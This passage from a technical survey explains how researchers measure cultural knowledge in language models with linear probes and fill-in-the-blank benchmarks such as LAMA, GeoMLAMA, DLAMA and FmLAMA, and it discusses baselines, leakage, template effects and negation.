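Since they shuffled the labels text by text, this figure is almost the same as the margin over guessing. The check can expose some mistakes in the procedure, such as putting copies of the same text in both the training and test sets, but it isn't the test of memorization that Hewitt and Liang proposed. Memorizing topics couldn't have helped much here anyway, because the two nationalities shared them.

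Leakage is the greater concern, since the words in the texts may reveal nationality. Jackson and colleagues trained another classifier on the words and word pairs in the finished texts. It scored only 37.1% in the repeated trials and 46.3% (25 out of 54) in the final test. They infer that the hidden states contain information about nationality that is absent from the texts' vocabulary.

The score of 37.1% is below the 50% that guessing would give, probably because of how the dataset was designed. Each prompt produced three British and three Chinese texts on the same topic. If one of the British texts is in the test set, at most two British texts on its topic remain for training, alongside as many as three Chinese ones. A classifier that mostly recognizes topics will then tend to label the British text Chinese. The score is a poor estimate of how much a reader could learn about nationality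 from the texts.

A larger problem, which even a perfect text-only classifier would have, is that the classifier is not given the prompt. The prompt mentions the nationality, and this can leave traces in all the later hidden states. A large gap between the two scores would therefore be expected if the texts were nearly identical in style and the hidden states retained the instruction. The low text-only score makes leakage from the prompt more plausible here, although such a score normally strengthens the case that a model has worked something out.

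The argument by Pimentel and colleagues leads to the same suspicion. Hidden states that depend on the prompt will generally contain some trace of it, whatever the model knows about Britain or China. How easily a linear classifier finds the nationality is more informative, but a model needs an accessible record of its instructions to follow them.

Jackson and colleagues also trained the classifier on one group of prompts and tested it on another. Accuracy ranged from 58.9% to 93.3%, and exceeded 84.4% in five of the six combinations. The classifier therefore probably did not depend on the topics of particular prompts, but leakage is still possible because every group included the instruction to write as a British or Chinese academic.

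To separate the explanations, researchers could run the finished texts through the model again without the prompts and train a new classifier on the resulting hidden states. If it still scored well, the texts themselves would have to contain signs of nationality that the model encodes. If its accuracy fell to 50%, the original classifier had probably been detecting the instruction. Researchers could also repeat the study with arbitrary labels, such as writers from two invented countries. A score near 97% would show that the method can succeed without any cultural knowledge.

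### The most common answer

If one of two labels is more common, a classifier can score above 50% by always choosing it, so a classifier's score has to beat this majority baseline. The baseline matters a great deal for the results that Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) report in *GYROval*. They wrote 224 short scenarios, each with two acceptable courses of action, to measure where models stand on two scales based on the World Values Survey. One scale runs from sacred to secular values and the other from obedience to emancipation, meaning autonomy, choice, equality and voice.

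The classifiers were trained on the hidden states of four models, using 60 scenarios per scale. The label appears to be the option the model itself chose, since the label proportions differ between models that read the same scenarios. The classifier therefore predicts the model's own leaning, not whether the model knows what people in some country value.

For Gemma-2-9b-it, the classifier was 96.7% accurate on the emancipation scale, but the majority baseline was 90.0%. On the secular scale, it was 93.3% accurate, compared with a baseline of only 63.3%. The table compares these results with others from the two studies, and its last column gives the share of the baseline's mistakes that the classifier eliminated.

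| Study | Label | Accuracy | Majority baseline | Margin in points | Mistakes eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson and colleagues | Nationality | 96.8% | 50.0% | 46.8 | 94% |
| Jackson and colleagues | Postdoc or student | 94.0% | 66.7% | 27.3 | 82% |
| Didenko and colleagues | Emancipation, Gemma-2-9b-it | 96.7% | 90.0% | 6.7 | 67% |
| Didenko and colleagues | Secular values, Gemma-2-9b-it | 93.3% | 63.3% | 30.0 | 82% |
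| Didenko and colleagues | Emancipation, Qwen3-8B | 68.3% | 51.7% | 16.6 | 34% |
| Didenko and colleagues | Secular values, T-lite | 93.3% | 53.3% | 40.0 | 86% |

A classifier's margin over the baseline can be small even when the information is easy to find. With a baseline of 90.0%, no classifier could have gained more than 10 points, and this one gained 6.7. But the result rests on very few cases. Gemma chose the less common option in only six of the 60 scenarios, and the classifier's advantage amounts to four correct answers, compared with 18 on the secular scale.

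The postdoc row shows why shuffled labels can't replace a majority baseline. Two thirds of the texts by Jackson and colleagues had a postdoc as their supposed author, so always answering "postdoc" would be right 66.7% of the time. Classifiers trained on shuffled labels averaged only 57.5% because they sometimes picked the rarer answer. The real classifier therefore had a selectivity of 36.5 points over the shuffled labels, but it beat the majority baseline by 27.3.

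The GYROval scores are also somewhat too high, because Didenko and colleagues chose each model's best layer using the same scenarios on which they report its accuracy. If the predictions from 36 layers were independent random guesses on 60 evenly divided scenarios, the best layer would typically get about 64% right. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the actual inflation is smaller, but it still makes the 68.3% for Qwen3-8B less impressive. Didenko and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report no significance tests for the margins. Jackson and colleagues avoided this inflation with their separate final test.

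The order and wording of the options may have helped the classifier too. In 129 of the 141 scenarios where Didenko and colleagues could identify the secular or emancipative option, it came second. The second option was also longer on average and contained more hedging. A classifier that seems to detect a preference for emancipation may therefore be detecting that the model is about to choose the second option. This is a particular concern for Gemma, whose best layers were the 40th and 37th of 42, close to where the model produces its answer. Training the classifier on one order of the options and testing it on the other would help to show whether it detects the value an option expresses or only the option's position.

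### Information that the model doesn't use

Even if a classifier beats the majority baseline, random labels and the words alone, and nothing in the prompt gives away the label, the model may not use the information. Belinkov describes an experiment with Ravichander and Hovy in which they trained models on data where some property of the sentences never varied. Knowing the property couldn't help with the task, but classifiers could still recover it from the models' hidden states. In other work he reviews, removing an easily readable property from the hidden states did not always harm a model's predictions much.

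The texts by supposed British and Chinese academics may be a cultural example. Jackson and colleagues looked at the positions where their classifier found the strongest signs of nationality. At those positions, hedging was more common in the British texts, at 3.4% against 2.3%, and the Chinese texts had more modifiers before the noun. But in the full texts, they found no significant differences in sentence structure, hedging or use of the passive. Hedging was slightly more common in the full Chinese texts, at 8.3% against 6.6%.

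They conclude that the model encodes cultural differences that barely show in its writing. Some of the contrast may come from the method, since they used the classifier to choose the positions and then compared the words found there. They leave open whether the nationality signal influences the writing at all, because testing this would require changing the hidden states and checking whether the text changes.

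## How did fill-in-the-blank tests come to be used for culture?

A classifier used as a probe may have learned the answers from the researcher's labels, and the model may never use the information the classifier finds. These doubts don't arise in the same form with a fill-in-the-blank test, because the researcher doesn't train anything and the answer is the model's own prediction. The method needs a model that can fill in blanks, which is mainly how BERT, released in 2018, was trained.

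### A training exercise reused as a test

In a cloze test, a person fills in words removed from a passage. Taylor described the procedure in 1953, and *BERT* (2018), which introduced the model of that name, cites it as the inspiration for the model's training. *RoBERTa* (2019), which presents an improved version of BERT, describes this training. The training program selects 15% of the tokens in a text at random. It replaces 80% of these with a special token that marks a gap, swaps another 10% for random tokens and leaves the last 10% unchanged, so about 12% of the text is blank. The model learns to predict the original token at every selected position by minimizing cross-entropy loss.

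To fill a gap, BERT converts the hidden state h at that position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It uses the same formula as a linear classifier probe, softmax(Wh + b), with a different weight matrix W. In the country classifier by Khanuja and colleagues, W had one row for each of 22 countries, and the researchers fitted it to labelled statements. BERT's W has one row for each of about 30,000 tokens and was learned during the model's original training, so a researcher only has to write a sentence with a gap.

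### LAMA

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark based on this idea, called LAMA (Language Model Analysis). Most of its items start as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). The largest group came from Wikidata, a volunteer-edited database of facts, and covered 41 relations with up to 1,000 facts each. For each relation, the researchers wrote one template by hand, such as "[S] was born in [O]". They filled in the subject, masked the object and had the model rank the possible words for the gap. They defined a model as knowing a fact if it could predict the missing object.

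They compared BERT with several other models, whose vocabularies ranged from about 30,000 to 800,000 tokens. A larger vocabulary contains more wrong words that can outrank the right one, so they restricted every model to the roughly 21,000 tokens that all the vocabularies shared. They also kept only single-token objects, because scoring longer names would have required further choices that could obscure the comparison. This rule allows Florence but would exclude many names from less widely documented cultures.

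Petroni and colleagues measure precision at k, which for one fact is 1 if the right word is among the model's k highest-ranked words and 0 otherwise. They average it over the facts in each relation and then over the relations. If a subject has several correct objects, they test each one separately and remove the other correct objects from the ranking.

Suppose a model fills the gap in "The staple food in Iran is ___" with "rice" at a probability of 0.40, "noodles" at 0.20, "bread" at 0.15 and "meat" at 0.05, and spreads the remaining 0.20 over the rest of the vocabulary. Rice and bread are both correct. When the expected answer is rice, the model's top word is right, so precision at 1 is 1. When the expected answer is bread, LAMA removes "rice" from the ranking and bread moves up to second place, behind noodles, so precision at 1 is 0 and precision at 2 or more is 1. Averaged over both facts,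 precision at 1 is 0.5 and precision at 10 is 1.

BERT-large, the bigger of the two original BERT models, got 32.3% of the Wikidata facts right with its first guess, though always giving each relation's most common answer would have scored 22.0%. It did best on one-to-one relations, such as capitals and their countries (74.5%), and worst on many-to-many relations (24.3%). Many cultural facts are of the second kind. For example, a dish has several ingredients, and an ingredient goes into many dishes.

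Petroni and colleagues also compared BERT with DrQA, a question-answering system that had learned from labelled examples and could look up Wikipedia articles. They rewrote 305 questions as blanks, turning "Who developed the theory of relativity?" into "The theory of relativity was developed by ___." When only the first guess counted, BERT-large scored 17.4% and DrQA 37.5%. When any of the top ten guesses could be right, the gap narrowed to 57.1% against 63.5%, a strong result for BERT-large, which had no training in answering questions and could not look anything up.

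The researchers warned that BERT might get facts right merely because it had learned which words tend to occur together. For one of their sample items, the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, BERT-large's top five words were Rome, Florence, Naples, Milan and Bologna. Florence is correct, but an Italian-sounding name would be enough to produce the whole list. So the text of a fill-in-the-blank test can also give clues to the answer, even without a classifier to learn them.

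### Whose facts?

LAMA tested general knowledge in English. Other researchers translated it into 53 languages to make mLAMA, which tests whether a model can retrieve the same facts in languages such as Korean or Arabic. *DLAMA* (Keleg and Magdy, 2023) examined 26 of LAMA's relations that involve people or places and found that 63.6% of the facts concerned 21 Western countries, mostly in Western Europe. A model might therefore score low in Korean because it knows little about Western countries such as France. One cause of this imbalance was that LAMA took its Wikidata facts from a collection limited to those that also appeared in the opening summaries of English Wikipedia articles.

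To test cultural knowledge, researchers replaced the facts in two main ways. The first was to ask people for new ones. For *GeoMLAMA*, annotators from the United States, China, India, Iran and Kenya chose 16 topics that exist everywhere but vary from place to place, such as wedding dress, traffic rules and how people dry clothes. They avoided festival names and other local terms, because a model might fail on account of a rare word rather than the custom itself. The same sentence could then be used for every country, with only the country's name and the right answer changing. The 3,125 items are 25 questions, each asked about five countries in five languages and five wordings.

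Annotators who knew each country supplied the answers. A survey then collected 33 responses across the five countries, and the benchmark includes the answers that a majority supported. With six or seven respondents per country on average, the survey can catch an annotator's mistake but reveals little about regional differences within a country such as India.

The second way was to use Wikidata again but select facts by country. Keleg and Magdy collected 78,259 triples for 20 relations and grouped them into three pairs, each comparing Western countries with Arab, Asian or South American ones. Within each relation, they preferred subjects with long Wikipedia articles, reasoning that editors of a long article are more likely to have checked the facts. The relations come from LAMA and include place of birth, official language and record label. The benchmark's cultural diversity therefore lies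 mainly in the people and things it covers, and it contains little about customs.

Zhou, Karidi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Mapo Tofu Contain Coffee?*, built a fill-in-the-blank test about food called FmLAMA. Each prompt names a dish and masks an ingredient, as in "Mapo tofu is a dish made with ___." They took each dish's ingredients and country of origin from Wikidata and left out dishes with more than one country of origin. The dataset has 33,600 entries in 250 languages, and the main English test uses 1,549 dishes from 14 countries.

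Wikidata's ingredient lists are short, with about two items per dish, and often incomplete. The entry for soy sauce chicken, for example, may list only chicken. The recorded answer can also be just one of several correct ones. For frico, an Italian dish, Wikidata gives cheese, but Zhou and colleagues consider mozzarella or feta equally valid.

### Several right answers, several tokens

The cultural benchmarks also changed LAMA's rule for items with more than one right answer. *GeoMLAMA* gives the model as many attempts as there are right answers and counts how many of them it gets. Keleg and Magdy mark the model correct if its top answer is any of the right ones, so both Africa and Asia are accepted for Egypt's continent. They also accept broader terms, such as "English" when the database lists American English as an official language of the United States, or "New York City" for a person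 born in a hospital in Queens.

Zhou and colleagues reward a model for placing all of a dish's ingredients high in the ranking. They use average precision:

AP = (1/n) × Σ P@k

where n is the number of listed ingredients and the sum covers only the ranks k at which one of them appears. P@k here means the share of the top k words that are correct, which differs from LAMA's definition. The average over all dishes is the mean average precision.

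The choice of rule makes a large difference. In the earlier example, the model ranked rice first, noodles second and bread third. The table shows the result of applying each of the four rules to that ranking.

| Benchmark | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA, precision at 1 | Rice succeeds; bread, tested separately, comes behind noodles | 0.50 |
| GeoMLAMA | One of the top two words is correct | 0.50 |
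| DLAMA | The top word is one of the correct ones | 1.00 |
| FmLAMA | (1/1 + 2/3) / 2 | 0.83 |

The number of candidate answers also differs. LAMA ranks about 21,000 tokens, while *GeoMLAMA* offers an average of 4.76 options, which include the right answers for all five countries and a few others of the same type. DLAMA uses every object that occurs with the relation in its data, which is only five for continents. FmLAMA uses every ingredient in the test set. A score of 30% can therefore be close to chance on one benchmark and far above it on another.

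All three dropped LAMA's restriction to single tokens, which would have excluded "chopsticks" in some models and most botanical names. They give a longer answer as many gaps as it has tokens and then combine the tokens' probabilities. *GeoMLAMA* averages the logarithms, which amounts to taking the geometric mean, and DLAMA also uses the geometric mean, following mLAMA. Zhou and colleagues take the ordinary average, so a name can rank high because one part of it fits the gap, even if the rest hardly does. For example, if one ingredient has token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01 and another has 0.3 and 0.3, the first ranks higher by the ordinary average (0.46 to 0.30) but lower by the geometric mean (0.09 to 0.30).

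*GeoMLAMA* adds a correction for words that are likely in any country. Its final score for an answer is

s = l − l′

where l is the average log probability with the country named and l′ is the same quantity with the country left out. Suppose that in "In China, people usually eat food with ___", "knives" scores −2.0 and "chopsticks" −2.3. Without "In China", they score −1.8 and −3.5. The corrected scores are −0.2 for knives and 1.2 for chopsticks, so chopsticks wins because naming China made it much more likely.

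### What models knew in 2022 and 2023

*GeoMLAMA* tested 11 multilingual models, including multilingual BERT (mBERT) and versions of mT5, a Google model in which an encoder reads the sentence and a decoder writes the missing part. Most average scores for a country or language were between 30% and 40%, compared with about 25% for guessing. Model size made little difference, with the largest model in each family scoring less than 2.5 points above the smallest.

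The best language for testing knowledge of a country was usually not its own. Across the 11 models, Persian most often gave the best results for Iran, but also for the United States. English did best for China and India. The paper suggests, on thin evidence, that people rarely write down what everyone around them already knows. Rice, China and "staple food" occur together in 25 sentences of the English Wikipedia and three of the Chinese one, but the rates are similar relative to each Wikipedia's size. The benchmark is also small, so Persian's 18-point lead over English on the United States with mT5-large amounts to about five of 29 answers.

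The detailed results raise a further problem. When the country's name was missing from the English sentences, mT5-large's average score over the five countries was 49.0%. With the name included, it fell to 35.9%. A likely reason is the correction for common answers. Several of the countries share many customs, so an answer that is plausible anywhere is often right, and the correction removes that advantage. But it means that a model could do well on the uncorrected test without distinguishing between the countries at all. (For the BERT-type models, the published figures with and without the country are identical, which must be an error.)

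Keleg and Magdy could use the same facts to compare models trained on different languages. The table gives the percentage of facts for which each model's first choice was correct. ArBERT, KyKim and BETO are versions of BERT for Arabic, Korean and Spanish.

| Model | Language of the sentences | Non-Western region | Facts about that region | Western facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arBERT | Arabic | Arab countries | 33.6 | 23.0 |
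| BERT-base | English | Arab countries | 27.5 | 31.3 |
| mBERT | Arabic | Arab countries | 13.7 | 15.1 |
| mBERT | English | Arab countries | 21.2 | 37.7 |
| KyKim | Korean | Asia | 22.1 | 19.5 |
| BERT-base | English | Asia | 38.3 | 31.9 |
| BETO | Spanish | South America | 16.0 | 26.5 |

A single row can't establish a bias, because one set of facts may be harder than the other. But arBERT does much better on the Arab facts, so they aren't harder for every model. The contrast with BERT-base suggests that a model's training text affects which region's facts it can retrieve.

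BERT-base did well on Asia because it had a strong tendency to answer "Japan" when prompted for where a work was created. That answer was right for 79.7% of the Asian items but helped with almost none of the Western ones, where the model scored 4.3%. Without the Western items, this tendency would have looked like knowledge. BETO's result shows a limit of using countries as proxies for culture. The benchmark counts Spain as Western, so a Spanish model's "own" culture is on both sides of the comparison.

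### Dishes and newer models

By the time Zhou and colleagues tested models on dishes, decoder models had overtaken BERT. On the English test, the decoder Llama3 reached a mean average precision of 31.0%, compared with 12.6% for BERT-base. A fixed list of the ten most common ingredients, used for every dish, scored 13.3%. BERT-base beat the list for only four of the 14 countries (the United States, India, China and Japan). For Italian dishes, BERT-base scored 8.1% and the list scored 18.1%. Even when a model can in principle fill in a blank, researchers may learn little from its answer if a constant answer does as well.

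Averaged over the models, scores were highest for India (22.2%) and the United States (22.0%) and lowest for Russia (7.4%). Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models favour American food. However, Llama3 scored highest for Iran, at 45.7%. That figure is uncertain because the test included only 21 Iranian dishes.

People familiar with each cuisine also judged Llama3's answers, accepting a listed ingredient, a reasonable substitute or a traditional ingredient missing from the database. They accepted 44.9% of the answers for Russian dishes, though Llama3's mean average precision for those dishes was only 11.8%. Part of this gap exists because the two measures work differently, but a good part of Llama3's apparent ignorance probably came from a mismatch with the database's short ingredient lists. The acceptance rate was highest for British dishes, at 72.3%, followed by American dishes at 70.3%.

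Scores also depended on the language of the test. On a smaller set of dishes with names in six languages, Llama3 scored 42.4% when the whole sentence was in English, 29.0% when only the dish's name was in Chinese, and 14.8% when everything was in Chinese. Recognizing the Chinese name was therefore only part of the difficulty. Llama3 also had to answer in the language of the sentence, so we can't tell from these results whether it had trouble understanding the request or finding the right Chinese word for an ingredient.

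Llama3's wrong answers were often typical of the dish's country. Pasta made up 47% of its wrong answers for Italian dishes, and butter made up 45% for French ones. The model seems to identify where a dish comes from and fill in a typical ingredient. Adding the country's name to the sentence raised scores further.

Researchers still use fill-in-the-blank tests alongside questions. *From Facts to Folklore* (2025) tested models' knowledge of Bengali terms in both formats. Every model did better on non-cultural terms than on cultural ones in both formats.

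### Survey questions as blanks

Unlike a question about a recipe, a question about values has no right answer that a model could retrieve from a database. So when Arora and colleagues adapted fill-in-the-blank tests to values in 2022, they used survey respondents' answers instead. They took 24 questions from a questionnaire by Geert Hofstede, a researcher on national cultures, and over 200 from the World Values Survey. They rewrote each question as a sentence with a blank and two opposing words that could fill it.

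This worked only for questions with a natural pair of opposites, so the survey's categories on economic values and post-materialism had to be left out. The blank also offers words only for the two ends of a ten-point scale, while a survey respondent can choose a point in the middle.

Professional translators translated the sentences into 13 languages, including Romanian, Greek, Tagalog and Korean. Each language had to be an official language of a country in the survey, with most of its speakers in or near that country, and have at least 10,000 Wikipedia articles. These conditions make it more reasonable to use a language to represent a country, but they exclude languages that many countries share, such as English and Spanish.

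Arora and colleagues tested mBERT and two other multilingual encoders, XLM and XLM-R. They scored each sentence as

score = log P(w⁺) − log P(w⁻)

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the words for the high and low ends of the survey's scale. If "important" has a probability of 0.06 and "unimportant" 0.02, the score is log 3, or 1.1. It would be the same if the probabilities were 0.006 and 0.002, so it doesn't matter how much probability the model gives to all the other words that could fill the gap. But unlike *GeoMLAMA*, this formula makes no allowance for one of the two words being more common in a language.

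On the human side, they converted each question's results to a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged them within a category, such as security or religious values. Disagreement within a country thus becomes a number in the middle of the scale. The model's scores have no such fixed scale, so Arora and colleagues compared the two by Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the values:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

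where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Suppose that a survey ranks four countries by how much people value security, and the model's scores give the same order except that the top two countries are swapped. The differences are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. A value near 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

The models' scores varied between languages, but the main comparisons with the surveys showed no significant alignment. Scores from different models also disagreed. With only 13 countries, a correlation must reach about 0.56 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the tests could have missed a moderate one. But they gave no good evidence that the values a model expresses in Turkish, for example, match those of people in Turkey.

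*Self-Alignment* (2024) later reused 237 of these fill-in-the-blank questions as prompts with two possible answers, and added examples of survey results to bring newer models' answers closer to those of people in each country.

### Answers that shift with further training

*The Echoes of Multilinguality* tested three sizes of mT5 on the same 237 blanks and then examined how the answers changed when training continued. For each blank, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova divided the probability of the first option by the combined probability of both, so probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01 give 0.75. They call the 237 results for a language its cultural profile. They built a matching profile for each country from the percentage of survey respondents on each side, counting moderate answers toward the nearer extreme.

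Before any further training, the profiles correlated poorly with the surveys, as in the earlier study. But on average, two of the three models gave the same answer to about 80% of the questions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. So the answers weren't just random, though models that learned from similar text could agree for reasons unrelated to any population's values.

The researchers then trained mT5-small on 2,000 more sentences in Persian, Korean, Hindi or Russian, taken from Wikipedia articles, the Bible or the Quran. A separate test used English news. Training on Wikipedia or news changed 7% to 35% of the answers, and training on religious texts changed 9% to 43%. Among the news sources, Reuters, which the researchers had chosen as politically neutral, tended to change the most answers. An answer counts as changed when the other option becomes more likely, so a model that was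 nearly undecided could switch after a very small adjustment.

Training on Korean mostly changed the same answers as training on Persian. On average, only 14% of the changes occurred with just one of the four languages. The changes should have differed more if each new language had brought its speakers' values with it. The language of the test mattered more, and answers in Persian changed more than those in any other language, whatever the extra text was.

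Some of the changes brought the profiles closer to survey results, but not always to those of the matching country. After training on the Bible, the German profile's correlation with survey answers from Germany rose by an average of 0.11, while its correlation with answers from Serbia rose by 0.26. The Tagalog profile moved closer to the answers from all four comparison countries (Germany, Pakistan, Serbia and Vietnam), which the researchers had chosen because their populations answered differently. Even so, the correlations remained low.

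## What can a fill-in-the-blank answer not show?

A model may fill in a blank incorrectly even though it knows the fact, or correctly even though it doesn't. Researchers working with LAMA had documented both errors by 2021, before the first cultural benchmarks of this kind appeared. Because the first error lowers a score and the second raises it, we can't tell from the score alone whether it understates or overstates what the model knows.

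### Wrong answers from a model that knows

Petroni and colleagues found that some templates worked better than others for the same relation, and argued that LAMA's scores are therefore a lower bound on the knowledge stored in a model. They compared this to a database that has only one name for each relation, where a search for "is-working-for" fails if the fact is stored under "works-for". The right word was also often ranked high when it wasn't first. BERT-large ranked it among its top ten guesses for about 60% of the Wikidata facts and among its top 100 for about 80%.

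Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, tested how much the scores could rise with better wording. They took new templates from Wikipedia sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a known fact, and made others by translating existing templates into German and back. They then used a separate set of facts to choose among the templates.

| Template used for each relation | BERT-base | BERT-large |
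|---|---|---|
| LAMA's own | 31.1% | 32.3% |
| Best single template | 34.1% | 39.4% |
| Weighted combination of templates | 39.6% | 43.9% |
| Any template that gives the right answer | 52.6% | 56.1% |

The last row overstates the models' knowledge, because they get about 40 attempts at each fact and some will succeed by luck. But the second row already changes the comparison between the models. The larger model scores barely higher than the smaller one with LAMA's templates, but leads by over five points with the best templates.

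Some templates fail for grammatical reasons. LAMA tests citizenship with "[S] is ___ citizen", which needs an adjective, but the database lists countries. For Jens Evensen, a Norwegian, BERT-base answered "Danish". This was wrong, but "Norwegian" would also have been marked wrong because the expected answer was "Norway". Accuracy on this template was 0%. Translated templates can fail in a similar way in languages such as Russian, where a noun's ending depends on its role in the sentence.

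Zhou and colleagues used five wordings with the same meaning in their test on dishes. Llama3's overall score had a reported spread of only 2.1 points, but Qwen2, another decoder, had a spread of 8.9 points on Greek dishes. Small differences between countries may therefore reflect the wording.

### Names of more than one token

LAMA accepts only single-token answers, so it also can't show whether a model knows facts whose answers are longer. Vocabularies have whole tokens mainly for common strings. In a mostly English vocabulary, "bread" is likely to be a single token, but the name of a Haitian festival or a Ghanaian garment probably isn't. *X-FACTR* (2020), a multilingual benchmark that allows longer answers, points out that even "United States" takes more than one token. The names of LAMA's subjects average 3.7 tokens in BERT-base's vocabulary, so few of them could have been used as answers.

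The problem is worse in languages that contribute little text to a shared multilingual vocabulary, because even their everyday words may be split. The restriction also makes the test easier, since the remaining answers are mostly words the model has seen often.

The later cultural benchmarks score whole phrases, which removes the restriction but creates other problems. The number of gaps reveals the length of the answer, and an encoder that fills all the gaps at once predicts each token without using its predictions for the others.

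### Right answers that come from the template

The lower-bound argument holds only if every correct answer reflects knowledge. If some are lucky guesses, a score can be too high as well as too low, so it is no longer a lower bound.

In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) built a second dataset with LAMA's 41 relations, but made the correct answers to each relation equally common. BERT-large scored 30.4% on LAMA and 16.5% on the new dataset. For each relation, the five most common correct answers covered 48% of LAMA's items but only 8% of the new ones. The model's five most common guesses, however, made up 58% of its guesses on LAMA and 52% on the new dataset, so it kept giving much the same answers when they were no longer likely to be right.

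Cao and colleagues also hid the subject, leaving sentences such as "___ was born in ___". In more than half of the relations, the model's predictions for the second gap correlated at over 0.6 with those it made when the subject was visible. They describe this as guided guessing, in which the template suggests a range of answers and the subject has only a moderate influence.

But the results on the balanced dataset also give evidence of knowledge. Always choosing the most common answer would score 1.7% on that dataset, compared with 22.0% on LAMA. BERT-large beat this baseline by almost 15 points on the balanced dataset and by only eight on LAMA.

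They also object to improved templates, because these tend to be the ones whose default guesses match the dataset's most common answers. For example, when asked where someone worked, a model answers correctly 40.3% of the time with "[S] was born in ___", which is about birthplace, but only 11.0% of the time with "[S] used to work in ___".

Guessing the most common answer explains only part of the gain for religion. LAMA's template for religion scored 0.6%, while Zhong and colleagues report 59.8% for a reworded template from Jiang and colleagues' collection. One religion is the right answer for 53.7% of the items, so always giving that answer would score nearly as well. But on the 219 items with a different answer, the new template scored 35.6% and the old one 1.4%.

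### A festival dish

Suppose a researcher tests two models on the sentence "At the harvest festival in [town], people eat ___" for 20 towns. Dumplings are the right answer for 11 of them. Model A always answers "dumplings", while model B varies its answer by town.

| Correct dish | Towns | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dumplings | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| Noodles | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Pancakes | 3 | 0 | 2 |
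| Porridge | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Accuracy over all towns | | 55% | 55% |
| Average accuracy per dish | | 25% | 59% |

The usual accuracy is the same for both, although A's answers show no knowledge of any particular town. Jiang and colleagues therefore also calculated the accuracy for each distinct answer and averaged the results, as in the last row. On LAMA, this cut the score for always giving the most common answer from 22.0% to 2.2%, while BERT-base's score with the original templates fell only from 31.1% to 22.8%. The researcher could also remove the town from the sentence. If a model still answers "dumplings" with the same confidence, its answer for a particular town is little evidence of knowledge about that town.

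A baseline can also change how a model's results compare across countries. In the test by Zhou and colleagues, Llama3 scored about the same on British dishes (32.2%) as on Chinese ones (30.4%). But the fixed list of common ingredients scored 18.7% on British dishes and 8.6% on Chinese ones, so Llama3 beat the list by 13.5 points on British dishes and 21.8 points on Chinese ones. On Russian dishes, it beat the list by only 1.1 points.

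A model can guess correctly from an item's name as well as from answer frequency. The name "soy sauce chicken", for example, reveals the dish's main ingredients. One remedy is to delete items with revealing names, as a harder version of LAMA does. BERT-base scored 21.8% on that version with the original templates, slightly below the 23.8% that always giving the most common answer would score.

### Negation and misleading words

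Many customs are prohibitions, so a cultural test needs models to handle the word "not" correctly. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, added negations to LAMA's sentences and checked whether the answers changed. BERT-large completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly". Negation left its top answer unchanged for 45% of the facts in many-to-one relations, such as places of birth, and for 54% in many-to-many relations.

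Because the model rarely changes its answer when a sentence is negated, a correct answer to "Observant Muslims do not eat ___" might show only that it associates the missing word with Muslims and eating. An unchanged answer can still be correct. If the model wrongly gives Rome as someone's birthplace, then completing "was not born in ___" with "Rome" makes a true sentence.

Kassner and Schütze also put misleading words before sentences that BERT-large had completed correctly. For example, the model completed "Talk? Birds can ___" with "talk". When the added word was one of the model's own high-ranking wrong answers, accuracy dropped by about 60 points in the two largest groups of relations. It still dropped by more than 40 points when 20 neutral sentences separated the word from the blank. Naming a country in a sentence about food could similarly make the country's best-known ingredients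 more likely answers, whether or not they belong in the dish.

They point out that the model also has no way to abstain when it lacks the answer. Ignoring answers below some probability threshold may not solve this. Petroni and colleagues found that BERT-large was more often right when it gave its first guess a high probability, but Kassner and Schütze found no threshold that would separate true completions of ordinary sentences from false completions of negated ones.

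### Prompts that learn the answers

An ordinary fill-in-the-blank test involves no training, but automatically optimizing the prompt does. Zhong and colleagues replaced the words of each template with lists of numbers, which they adjusted to make the right answers more likely for 800 training facts per relation. They kept BERT frozen. Accuracy on LAMA rose from 31.1% with the original templates to 48.6%.

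They then optimized prompts for a version of BERT with random weights, which can't know any facts. On a slightly reduced test set, it scored 19.9%, compared with 50.8% for the trained model. None of the training facts were in the test set, but the two sets shared some patterns. For example, Antarctica was the answer for 72% of the items about continents, and organizations with "football" in their names were usually members of FIFA.

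Zhong and colleagues next divided the facts into easy ones, which simple models could predict from the training data, and hard ones, which they couldn't. Optimizing the prompt raised accuracy from 41.5% to 75.6% on the easy facts, but only from 24.3% to 33.0% on the hard ones. The gain on the hard facts is better evidence of hidden knowledge, though the researchers caution that some of these facts might also be predictable in other ways.

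Even an ordinary rewording can change a model's default answer. Changing "has the position of ___" to "has the position of a ___" raised BERT-base's share of "bishop" answers from 9.5% to 50.9%, although the correct share was 27.3%. Anyone who tunes prompts on cultural facts therefore needs a control with random weights and a test on answers that aren't common in the training data.

### Sentences without templates

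Another solution is to take sentences that people have written and hide a word or phrase. *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing* (Shaier, Bennett and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 models on ten datasets. The models' rankings often differed between template sentences and human-written ones, and the models repeated the same answers more often on the templates. On matching items, scores differed by up to 42%.

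*MALAMUTE* (Shaier, Baker and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to 71 university textbooks in English, Spanish and Polish, producing 116,887 items whose answers can have several tokens. An encoder ranks every term in the dataset, while a decoder writes an answer, which counts as correct if it contains the right term. One item, from an anthropology textbook, describes a group called "untouchables" and has "dalits" as the answer.

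Each item comes as a single sentence and as a full paragraph in which all other occurrences of the term are hidden. Llama-3.1-405B, a large decoder, scored 57.5% on the English sentences and 67.0% on the paragraphs. Shaier and colleagues infer that models may know considerably more than short prompts suggest. However, Cao and colleagues had found that added context helps mainly when it contains the answer or lets the model reconstruct it. Hiding the term removes the answer from the paragraph, but the model may still be able to reconstruct it from the remaining text.

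The textbooks are also free online, so a model may have memorized the sentence during training. A textbook sentence about a custom may reflect how outsiders describe it. Natural sentences reduce the influence of templates, but a cultural test would still need sentences written by people who know the culture.

### Blanks in newer models

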